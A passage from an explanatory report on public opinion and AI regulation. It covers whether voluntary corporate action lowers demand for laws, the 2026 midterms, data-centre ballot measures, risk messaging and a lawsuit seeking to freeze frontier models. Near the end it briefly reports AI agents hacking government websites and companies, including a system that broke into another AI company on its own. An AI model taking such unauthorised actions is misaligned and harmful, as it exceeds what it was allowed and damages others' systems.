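The survey ended in mid-2023, and AI has since become a much larger political issue, so more local officials may now expect to deal with it. It also left out state legislators, members of Congress and the staff of regulators, who have far more power over AI companies. Their answers would matter most in judging whether governments and developers wait for each other to act.

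### Judging others and judging oneself

Most of the Delphi experts did not have to rate the responsibility of their own kind of institution. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, and universities had no category of their own in the ratings. Only 12 worked in government and 9 at frontier AI companies, the two groups that received the highest responsibility ratings.

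How Saeri and colleagues recruited the panel may also have affected the ratings. They invited people from a database of experts, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached professional networks and let people nominate themselves through a public form. Of the 826 people whose invitations could be tracked, 163 took part. North America and Europe accounted for 79% of the panel. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. A less worried panel might have rated every party's responsibility lower, though it would not necessarily have ranked the parties differently.

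Studies of insiders are difficult because the people who know the most may have reasons not to talk. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), researchers approached 37 people, many of whom they had connections with, and eight agreed to talk. Two of the eight asked to see the questions in advance to check that they had approval to discuss the subject. The researchers suspected that people were wary because admitting they know about a risk can expose them to legal liability. Engineers who do talk may be unusually concerned about safety, or unusually careful to say what their employer would approve of. O'Donovan and colleagues had a similar problem in a larger study, with a response rate of 7.6%.

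The experts and the engineers disagree less than they seem to, because the Delphi panel rated companies while the interviewers questioned individual employees. An engineer who considers safety the company's job agrees with the experts about where the duty lies. The danger is that a company can accept the duty without assigning it to anyone. Its engineers would then be relying on a safety team that did not exist or could not stop a release, and a survey limited to whether the company was responsible would not reveal the problem.

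## Experiments on whether trust in others' action lowers demand for regulation

People who believe companies are already dealing with a problem may see less need for a law. Researchers call this crowding out, because companies' voluntary action displaces support for regulation. If it happens with AI, voters who rely on developers' safety teams will put less pressure on legislators than they otherwise would.

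However, support for a law can fall for reasons other than reliance on companies. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) describes two ways news of companies' efforts could reduce demand. A law may seem less useful because part of the problem is already gone. It may also seem more costly because companies that have made the cheap improvements have only expensive ones left, and people who worry about that cost are not leaving the problem to the companies.

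Companies may regulate themselves to avoid a law. Egorov and Harstad, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a company whose critics can boycott it. If there is a public regulator, the company regulates itself to prevent stricter rules, and the critics continue their boycott to make those rules more likely. The public does not necessarily lose if the company avoids stricter rules. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, point out that self-regulation can save some of the costs of making and applying rules, if companies do what they claim.

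### Voluntary programmes that made strict laws less popular

The strongest evidence that voluntary action crowds out support for regulation comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) report experiments with American voters, activists and government officials. Modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups.

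According to their *Supporting Information* (2018), 1,708 adults represented the general public. The activists were 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, which protects birds, and 1,722 people who had signed an online petition on climate change. The officials, 923 in 2015 and 608 in 2016, came from all levels of government, though about three-quarters or more of each year's group worked in local government.

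Malhotra and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic containers for food and drink, then asked again after having them imagine that companies had voluntarily done something less drastic. They varied how many companies joined the voluntary programme (all or half) and how ambitious it was. In the packaging example, manufacturers promised containers with at least 70% recycled content in the ambitious version and 30% in the modest one. Other participants considered tuna fishing, car fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides or wind turbines.

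The table gives the change in activists' support for the strict rule, on a scale from 0 to 100, after they read about the first programme on each issue.

| Voluntary programme | Audubon supporters | Petition signatories |
|---|---|---|
| All companies, ambitious | −20 | −20 |
| All companies, modest | −15 | −12 |
| Half the companies, ambitious | −6 | −3 |
| Half the companies, modest | −4 | −1 |

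Malhotra and colleagues found that even people committed enough to sign a petition wanted much less regulation if the whole industry had acted. Their support for regulation hardly fell if half the companies stayed out. These activists gave some weight to how ambitious the action was, but less than to how many companies took part. Across the experiments, the effects were strongest when every company in an industry joined.

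Some of the modest programmes promised very little change. One question was about a law requiring every new car to reach 60 miles per gallon by 2020. The car companies' modest promise was 40, when existing rules already required an average of 38 or 39. Few participants are likely to have known about those rules, and they read about only one level of ambition on each issue, so they had nothing to compare the promise with. An industry may therefore gain much of the political benefit of self-regulation without changing much, as long as every company takes part.

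The best-supported result is that programmes had a much larger effect when the whole industry joined. Participants answered the same question before and after reading about a programme, which may have made them think they were expected to change their answer. That expectation cannot explain the difference between programmes, because all participants read about a programme and were randomly assigned which one.

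Participants in the experiment also had to suppose that the companies had acted, so the results show how people respond once they accept this, not whether a press release would persuade them of it. A fall in support for regulation can also be reasonable. If wind-power companies had cut bird deaths by 60%, a person could sensibly lose interest in banning turbines from areas where birds are at risk. Losing interest after a cut of 25% is harder to defend.

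The results for officials matter because officials can stall a law that the public wants. But only about 9% of the officials Malhotra and colleagues invited in 2015 completed the survey, and about 6% in 2016. Federal officials made up just 11% of the 2015 sample and 6% of the 2016 sample, so the results are weak evidence about the people who would write a national law.

### Swiss voters and greenwashing

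In late 2019, Kolcava tested how 2,112 Swiss voters responded to real companies' environmental claims. Some participants read about retailers' efforts to reduce disposable plastic, and others about car importers' efforts to sell more climate-friendly cars. For each industry, another group read the same text and then an article accusing the companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating how much they do for the environment. A comparison group read a neutral text about a parliamentary procedure.

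The table shows how far each text moved the average answer on a seven-point scale, relative to the neutral text.

| Statement | Plastic: companies' efforts | Plastic: efforts and accusation | Cars: companies' efforts | Cars: efforts and accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companies' measures are effective | −0.04 | −0.83 | −0.08 | −0.54 |
| Companies should have to report on their measures | −0.22 | −0.19 | −0.03 | +0.24 |
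| A law should drastically cut use | −0.13 | −0.04 | +0.14 | +0.18 |
| Consumers are responsible | −0.31 | +0.42 | +0.02 | +0.06 |

Only the four changes larger than 0.3 points are statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of them is in support for regulation. The activists in the American experiment moved by the equivalent of 0.7 to 1.2 points on this scale when a whole industry acted. A drop of that size in Switzerland would have been easy to detect.

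The likely reason is that the companies' claims did not persuade participants. Those who read about the companies' efforts rated them as stronger but no more effective. Malhotra and colleagues, by contrast, had told people to assume that companies had acted. Voluntary measures may therefore crowd out support for regulation only if people believe the measures work, and an announcement alone may not convince them.

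The accusation of greenwashing is a better test of whether such beliefs matter, because it clearly reduced confidence in the companies. Yet it barely increased demand for regulation. People who read the accusation as well as the text about the companies' efforts were 0.16 points more favourable to compulsory reporting than those who read only about the efforts, a difference that could be due to chance. They were no more favourable to a law that would cut use. Many people apparently want or oppose regulation for reasons that have little to do with how well companies behave. On plastic, support for a law also had limited room to rise, because it was already 5.1 out of 7 among those who had read the neutral text.

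Participants who read that retailers were reducing plastic thought consumers less responsible for doing so, while those who read the accusation thought consumers more responsible. This result is the closest to diffusion of responsibility in its original sense, because beliefs about who else was acting changed how participants divided the duty. But the effect appeared only for plastic, and Kolcava did not measure whether anyone bought more or less of it. Kolcava also suggests that people who feel they must make up for the companies' failure may try to do so through their own shopping and ask less of government. If so, a stronger sense of personal duty would not necessarily increase demand for regulation.

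The averages may also hide opposite reactions. After reading about the companies' efforts, left-leaning participants and those who cared most about the environment wanted less government intervention, while right-leaning participants wanted slightly more, though that increase could be due to chance. An earlier paper, *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021), found crowding out in at least one setting. It is listed on *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*, a project page of the Swiss research programme NRP 73.

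### When companies' action raises support for a law

Voluntary action could also increase demand for regulation, by drawing attention to a problem and showing that a solution is practical. Dana and Nadler tested whether it raises or lowers demand in two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They found that an announcement by companies can increase public support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's politics. They suggest that legislators use companies' endorsements in their own campaigns to inform the public.

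Dana and Nadler's results conflict less with those of Malhotra and colleagues than they seem to, because the two studies asked about different kinds of laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond the voluntary programme, such as a ban on plastic containers when companies had promised more recycled content. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make the companies' own new practice compulsory. A person could lose interest in the ban and still want every manufacturer to use recycled plastic. Companies that have already changed also have less to lose from such a law, and it would stop competitors from undercutting them.

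For AI, a promise to test models before release might weaken support for a pause in development but strengthen support for compulsory testing. A survey that asked only whether people wanted "more regulation" could miss both changes.

People who have acted on a problem themselves might also feel that they have done their part and want a law less. *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law. Offering some participants the opportunity to invest in a climate-friendly fund did not reduce their donations to political causes or their intention to vote for the law, and the estimates suggest a modest increase in support. In an earlier version, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023) put the Swiss sample at 2,051 and noted that actual voting and investment patterns across Switzerland agreed with the experiment. A replication in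 the United Kingdom gave similar results.

The study does not contradict Malhotra and colleagues, because it concerns reliance on one's own contribution rather than on other people's. Its measures are stronger than theirs in one respect, because donating costs something and ticking a box in favour of a ban does not.

Research on this question is still limited. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) call the work on whether voluntary corporate efforts alter support for regulation "small but growing".

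### Who should write the rules for AI

Experiments on AI have mostly measured what kind of regulation people prefer. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between two proposals at a time. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from either government authorities or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features were combined at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one attracted people.

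Safety had the largest effect. Participants chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. The gap between government-written and company-written proposals was roughly 3 percentage points. On average, participants rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the middle of the scale.

Participants in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred rules written by government, but Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology companies. Lundgren and Tallberg think people may look to alternatives where the state is less equipped to govern a complex technology. If so, Brazilians may have little confidence in their government rather than great faith in companies. Preferences also varied by subject, with participants favoring government rules for policing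 and warfare but having no clear preference for the workplace.

Lundgren and Tallberg described every option as a "proposed regulation", even when companies would develop it, so participants may have assumed that somebody would enforce the companies' rules. They may also have cared more about what a rule was for than who wrote it. Either explanation could reconcile the 3-point gap with polls in which few people trust AI companies. Someone who picks a safety rule written by companies over an innovation rule written by government does not necessarily want to leave companies alone.

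The experiment provides causal evidence about which features make a proposal popular. It cannot show whether believing that companies are already making AI safe lowers demand for regulation, because it did not vary that belief.

### Does trust in AI companies reduce support for regulation?

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people how much confidence they had in technology companies. This confidence was not significantly related to whether they agreed that AI requires regulation. If trusting companies made people complacent, those with more trust should have been less likely to agree.

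An American survey from mid-2023 mostly suggests the opposite. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 1,099 adults. Their measure of trust was close to a measure of how people expect companies to behave. It included whether respondents believed that the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and that the creators of an AI could control all its current and future versions.

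People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI down. A 1.8-point increase in trust, a typical difference between respondents, was associated with about 0.4 points less support on a seven-point scale, after controlling for demographics and other kinds of trust. The link with support for banning the most advanced systems was weaker. Bullock and colleagues suggest that people who trust the companies may expect them to adopt safeguards voluntarily, in which case trust would crowd out demand for regulation.

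When the analysis accounted for how dangerous people thought AI was, the link between trust in companies and support for slowing AI fell by about half, and the link with support for bans disappeared. Trust may make AI seem safer and therefore make regulation seem less necessary, in which case this adjustment hides some of trust's effect. Alternatively, people who already think AI is harmless may trust its makers and oppose restrictions for that reason, without relying on the companies at all. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish these explanations.

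This may help explain the different results. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimate also controlled for perceived risk, so it would have missed any effect trust had by making AI seem safer. Their question about regulation was much broader, too. Someone who trusts OpenAI to be careful may agree that AI "requires regulation" and still oppose slowing it down. In addition, one survey covered seven countries and asked about technology companies in general, while the other covered one country and asked mainly about AI developers.

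Trust in government had the opposite relation to support for restrictions in the American data, but only after Bullock and colleagues adjusted for trust in companies and in AI itself. With those adjustments, people with more trust in government were more willing to slow AI development and to ban advanced systems. Without them, trust in government had almost no relation to support for either policy, so the finding depends heavily on the statistical model. The trust measure included whether people thought governments have the power to regulate AI, and people may not bother to ask for regulation from a government they think cannot provide it. A belief that government can act may therefore raise demand for action, even if a belief that it has already acted would lower it. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for regulating AI.

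### Two AI experiments that come closer

For an online experiment in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. But these messages made AI look less harmful, so participants could want less regulation without thinking that anyone was managing the harm.

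*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a 2025 survey of AI researchers and the public, varied the description of a company's safeguards. Participants imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest model had experiences of its own. Among the AI researchers, 54% supported the project when the description did not mention safeguards, compared with 22% when it stated that there were none.

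So AI researchers, at least, care whether a company has safeguards. But the experiment measured support for the project, and a person who approves of a careful company's project may still want a law to restrain careless ones. The scenario was also unusual because it asked participants to accept that an AI could have experiences. Safeguards might affect their opinions about a chatbot or a cyberattack differently.

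### How far the environmental results apply to AI

None of these AI experiments told participants what companies had promised to do about safety and then asked which laws they wanted. The argument that AI companies' promises weaken demand for regulation still relies mainly on the environmental experiments and correlations like those Bullock and colleagues found.

Distrust is one reason to expect a smaller effect for AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that 43% of people polled thought the regulations AI companies had proposed for their industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. People who think this way may respond to a safety promise as the Swiss did to retailers' claims, noticing it but not believing that it works. But another 33% said they did not know enough to judge, and a well-publicised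 promise might still sway them.

Incomplete participation should also limit the effect. In the American experiment, an ambitious programme that half the industry joined reduced activists' support for regulation far less than a modest one that everybody joined. Voters who know that some developers have refused to promise anything should feel little reassurance, especially about dangers that a single careless developer could cause. But voters who hear that "the leading AI companies" have signed an agreement may not notice that other developers haven't.

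AI companies benefit from the difficulty of judging AI safety. Modest environmental programmes reduced American voters' support for strict rules, even though most descriptions of the programmes included figures, such as miles per gallon, that voters could use to judge them. A promise to "evaluate models for dangerous capabilities" gives people even less information to judge it by. If people believe such promises, they may give a superficial test as much credit as a thorough one.

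The size of the environmental effects cannot be applied to AI. Each effect was measured for a particular law and promise, so a 15-point fall in support for banning plastic containers does not imply a similar fall in support for AI inspections. Most of the American examples involved bans, while many proposals for AI oversight are much less drastic. Voluntary testing could as easily prepare people to accept a law on testing as make it seem unnecessary.

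### An experiment on AI promises and existing laws

A direct test would randomly assign people to read a short, accurate text about AI companies' safety commitments, the commitments and the evidence on whether companies had kept them, the AI laws already in force, or an unrelated topic. To test whether participation matters as much for AI as it did for the environment, the study could tell some readers of the commitments that all the major developers had joined and others that some had not. That part would have to use a hypothetical agreement to avoid misleading people about the real ones.

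Participants would then give their views on at least two laws, one that made the companies' existing commitments compulsory and a stricter one that might, for example, let inspectors stop a release. If the text lowered support for the stricter law but raised support for the other, the results would match the pattern in the environmental studies.

The researchers would also have to find out why opinions had changed. They could ask participants how likely companies were to prevent a serious accident, how dangerous AI was, and how much a new law would cost. It would be good evidence of reliance on the companies if people rated the danger as highly as before but wanted less regulation because they expected the companies to deal with it, rather than because they had become less worried. These answers would still give weaker evidence than the random assignment itself, because people who became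 more confident in companies might differ in other ways from those who did not.

To measure effort, an experiment would have to ask participants to give up money or time. They might divide a small bonus between themselves and a group that campaigns for AI oversight, or choose whether to spend ten minutes writing to their representative.

The same experiment could examine second-order beliefs, meaning what people think other people believe. Lundgren and Tallberg, and separately Bullock and colleagues, analysed what respondents themselves wanted, but not whether they knew that so many others agreed. Participants could guess what percentage of the public wants compulsory safety tests, and a random half could then learn the true figure.

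People who had underestimated public support for the law might be more willing to speak up after learning the true figure, or they might decide that the campaign didn't need them. Donations and letters would increase in the first case and fall in the second, even if people's own support for the law didn't change. A politician might react differently from a voter, because a large majority makes a law safer to propose.

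Such an experiment would need about 2,200 people in each group to reliably detect a change as small as the 0.16 points in Kolcava's study, if answers varied as much as those of the Swiss voters. Kolcava had about 700 people for each kind of text.

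## Whether public concern turns into political pressure

Public concern becomes political pressure when people vote, write letters, march, donate or join a campaign because of an issue, and politicians expect to gain or lose by how they respond. Telling a pollster that AI needs stricter rules is not enough. By the autumn of 2026, most Americans were worried about AI and wanted safeguards, but few chose a candidate for that reason. Many did vote against data centres, which house the computers that run AI.

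### Why worried people may do nothing

A worried voter might do nothing about AI because the issue has low salience for her, meaning that other issues matter more to her. If she chooses between candidates on the price of groceries, a candidate who opposes AI laws can still win her vote and has no reason to change his mind. She might also think, like Olson's citizen, that her effort would make no difference. She might not know whom to press or what to ask for, since Congress, her state legislature, a regulator and the companies could all do something. Her inaction is diffusion of responsibility only if she holds back because she believes somebody else will deal with the problem.

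An ordinary poll cannot distinguish between these reasons, because in each case the person agrees and does nothing. Researchers could distinguish between them better by giving randomly chosen groups different information and counting how many people in each group then write to their representative.

| Reason for doing nothing | Information that should increase letters |
|---|---|
| Other issues matter more | How AI affects something the person already cares about, such as her job |
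| One letter changes nothing | Evidence that the representative is undecided and has received only a few letters |
| Nobody obvious to press | The name of the committee chair, the date of the hearing and the text of the bill |
| Somebody else will act | Evidence that no agency or campaign group is working on the problem |

The test for reliance on others is the hardest to interpret, because people who learn that nobody is working on a problem may either act or conclude that it is hopeless. The researchers would therefore also have to ask whether participants thought the bill could still pass.

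An issue can also have low salience because people rely on others to handle it. Airline passengers, for instance, rarely vote based on aircraft inspection because they trust the inspectors. Some voters may rank AI low for the same reason, so AI's place at the bottom of a list of priorities does not rule out diffusion of responsibility. But reliance on government can explain the low ranking for only a minority of Americans, since about two-thirds did not expect its AI policy to work.

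### AI in the midterm elections

Polls differ widely on how important AI was to American voters in November 2026. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives figures from AP-NORC and Gallup, and *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports further answers from the same AP-NORC survey. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports exit polls. The lowest figure comes from Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, who is quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

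| Pollster | Question | AI or data centres | A leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | A major factor in the vote | Data centres: over half | not reported |
| AP-NORC | Among the most important issues for the vote | AI: 35% | Economy: 85% |
| AP-NORC | A high priority for the next Congress | New AI laws: about 40% | Cost of living: about 80% |
| Gallup | Extremely important to the vote | Data-centre construction: 30% | Iran: 47% |
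| Cygnal | What drove the vote | AI: 1% | not reported |

These results are compatible because a voter can call many issues important but have only one main reason for her choice, which is apparently what the Cygnal question asked for. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war topped Gallup's ranking in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026).

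If 1% of voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by two percentage points, which could decide a close race. But voters who care about AI put no pressure on a candidate they would support regardless. According to the CBS exit polls, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but many would have done so anyway, so this does not show that the issue changed their votes.

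Journalists and campaign staff gave the issue more weight than the Cygnal figure implies. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats, who won control of Congress, and that well-funded political committees in favour of rapid AI development had struggled to turn their spending into victories. One such network, Leading the Future, had announced about $100 million in backing in August 2025 and supported candidates from both parties. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown focused much of his successful Senate campaign on data centres and called his opponent "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). But voters were also unhappy about prices and a war that year, so his victory is weak evidence that the attack worked.

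Exit polls can also miss pressure that has already had its effect. If a governor drops his support for data centres in September because he fears losing votes, voters have no reason to punish him for that support in November. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought something like this had happened. He noted that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, who lost, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who won, had both grown more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. But Mamo had not seen either governor's private polling, so he was guessing at their motives.

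After the election, Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on. Mills reports that respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. They evidently wanted the new Congress to act on AI, though hardly any of them had voted on the issue. Diffusion of responsibility could explain this if voters assumed that Congress would regulate AI without their pressure. Voters may also simply have had other priorities, since someone can care most about grocery prices and still want AI companies kept in check.

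It is hard to measure how far AI has risen among voters' concerns. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). By October 2026, about a third of Americans counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. That suggests a rise, but the questions differed too much to show its size. *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (PBS News, 2026) does report a comparison over time, which found Americans more concerned about AI's effect on the environment than a year earlier.

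### Letters, petitions, protests and membership

There is much less evidence on forms of pressure other than voting, though these could reveal more about how much effort people will make. A letter about an AI bill concerns only that bill, whereas a vote covers every issue at once. The forms also require different amounts of time and money. Signing an online petition takes a minute, but joining a march can take a day, and a group's paying members give it money every year. A rise in signatures without any rise in marchers or members would suggest that people cared a little more about AI, but not enough to give up much time or money for it.

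Internet searches are a weak substitute for such counts, because they show curiosity more than commitment and people can support a law without looking it up. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through several prominent warnings, including the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

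Campaigns do not need to mobilise the average citizen, however. Trippenbach and colleagues used the five-country survey to identify the groups that seemed easiest to mobilise. One group, which they call "Tech-Positive Urbanites", would number about 20 million adults across the five countries. Its members use AI eagerly but worry about its risks, and they join protests far more often than other people. The researchers chose the groups partly for their readiness to take civic action, so this readiness does not show that AI motivates them to protest. But because they already protest often, a modest rise in their concern might produce more pressure than a large rise among people who never protest.

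### Why data centres bring people out

Local opposition to data centres is the clearest case of Americans acting on an AI-related issue. On 3 November 2026, communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures, and the side opposed to development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects, including data centres.

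Ohio had 21 of the measures. Trapnell reports that five of its communities, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centres outright, and that four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Some votes elsewhere were only advisory. Illinois voters, for example, voted against new facilities in ballot questions, but the results did not bind officials.

The vote did not divide along party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions. In a national Quinnipiac poll in September, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community and 21% supported one.

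Opponents of a data centre have several advantages over people who worry about AI in general. They know what harm they expect and where, who will decide (the town council or the voters), and when. Each opponent also has more influence. If 2,000 other people vote and each is equally likely to choose either side, the chance of a tie, which one more vote would break, is about √(2/(π × 2,000)), or 1.8%. With 2 million other voters, it is about 0.06%. The chance is far smaller in a lopsided contest of either size, but a resident can also speak at a council hearing, where persuading a handful of people may be enough.

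The 40 victories make residents' effort look greater than it was. Most people who voted on a data centre were presumably at the polls anyway to choose members of Congress, so opposing it took them a few seconds. A much smaller number of people did the work of getting the measures onto the ballot and campaigning for them. The 41 communities are also not a representative sample of American towns, because measures appeared only where residents or officials had put them on the ballot.

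Many of the motives were local. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists energy bills, land use, local control and the speed of construction. Trapnell adds water and noise. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. On this evidence, people mobilised because they expected higher bills or other harm close to home, and they had begun long before there was a measure to vote on.

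But some voters seem to have used data centres as a concrete target for their objections to AI as a whole. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless", and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. When they heard that data centres support services such as Netflix and satellite navigation, some answered that those already worked well enough. Mamo thought voters were angry less about any one thing AI was doing than about a world changing too fast and slipping out of their control.

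Separating the effect of a clear target from the effect of cost and nearness requires cases that have one without the other.

| | A known decision-maker and a specific decision | No obvious decision to influence |
|---|---|---|
| Personal or nearby harm | A data centre on the edge of town | Losing one's job to AI |
| Distant or uncertain harm | A bill that requires safety tests of frontier models | Human extinction caused by AI |

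Job loss is the most informative comparison because it would cost most people far more than a higher electricity bill, and they worry about it. Yet in focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, participants rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. Mamo met young union members in Michigan who were afraid for their careers, but when asked in a *Newsweek* discussion how policymakers should respond, he said nobody had a robust set of answers yet. He thought even rules about layoffs would be hard to enforce, because it is difficult to tell when automation caused them.

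A costly, personal harm is apparently not enough to mobilise people if they cannot see what to demand or from whom. A clear target probably explains part of the difference between jobs and data centres. The comparison is imperfect because people who feel they ought to retrain see the problem as theirs to solve, while nobody expects residents to make a data centre quieter themselves. It is harder to say whether a clear target would be enough without a nearby harm. Researchers could test this by comparing how many people contact their legislators about a frontier safety bill in districts whose representatives have the deciding votes and in similar districts whose representatives don't.

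Blocking data centres also does little to make AI developers more careful. A town that bans a data centre avoids the noise and the demand for power, but the company can build elsewhere, and a ban in Ohio doesn't require anyone to test a model. Mamo himself opposed a national ban because some places want the investment. If politicians respond to the anger by restricting data centres, they may satisfy the voters who were ready to act. The remaining supporters of safety testing may then be people who have done nothing more than tell a pollster they want it.

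### Which warnings move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* instead attributes the lack of pressure to campaigners giving the wrong warning. Trippenbach and colleagues think that the risks of AI include human extinction, but they argue that telling people so will not mobilise them. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message or cling to what they already believe. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid progress in AI sound unrealistic. And they respond best to dangers they can connect with their own lives, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

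In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method stops people from rating everything as important.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then those about weapons of mass destruction. The messages about children were the most consistent. Existential risk had the lowest score overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which shows how much a theme's score can depend on the wording of three sentences.

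The method measures only how messages compare with one another, not how many people any of them would persuade to act. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they did not count signatures or letters. Their focus groups give a reason for caution, because participants seldom connected jobs, the highest-scoring theme, with politics.

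They also discuss an apparent counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion and policy although a full nuclear war had never happened. They answer that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. On this account, a warning of extinction can move people once they have seen something like a small version of the disaster.

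The surge of attention that began in September 2026 is an imperfect test of the argument. It followed a researcher's warning of human extinction, so such warnings can evidently attract attention. Trippenbach and colleagues had allowed for that but expected most people to then dismiss the message. Yet most of Quinnipiac's respondents that month were concerned about human survival, which does not look like dismissal. Recent events may have made the danger easier to picture, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons, though to a lesser degree. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) mentions AI agents that had hacked government websites and companies, including an OpenAI system that broke into another AI company on its own in July. If those incidents had that effect, the surge fits the argument better than it first appears to.

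The election supports the claim that attention to extinction does not readily lead to action. Two months after the surge began, hardly anyone voted mainly because of AI, and the campaigns that won at the ballot box concerned buildings and electricity. But voters had no measure about extinction to vote on, so the result could reflect either a weak message or the lack of such a measure. Repeating the 2025 message test would show whether existential risk still comes last. A better version would add a group that sees no message and link every message to the same real petition, so that researchers could count how many people sign.

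### Four organisations go to court

On 12 November 2026, nine days after the election, four nonprofits sued five leading AI developers in San Francisco. The plaintiffs were Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the consumer group Public Citizen, which announced the suit in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying more capable models. They also want the judge to bar AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into such models, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

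The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and self-improving AI. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. They cite as evidence cyberattacks by AI systems and the executives' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity.

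They also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats, ABC News reports. That claim matters because a private party can sue under this law only if it has lost money or property. A citizen who is frightened of AI but has lost neither would probably not qualify, so she has a legal reason to leave such lawsuits to an organisation.

The organisations also avoid most of the obstacles that individuals face. Their staff are paid to work on such issues even when voters rank other issues higher. A lawsuit has named defendants and a specific demand, and a judge has to rule on it, whereas a legislator can ignore a letter. One successful suit would be enough to stop the companies for everyone's benefit, so the plaintiffs are more like the engineer who can report a flaw than like Olson's citizen. Public Citizen also fits Olson's account of lobbies that grow out of other activities,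 since it campaigned on drug prices, energy and health care before it sued over AI.

The lawsuit is weak evidence of public pressure, because four organisations can sue without broad support and a judge is not supposed to consider how popular their cause is. By 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on the allegations. The suit does show that some organised groups were unwilling to leave the matter to the companies or wait for the new Congress.

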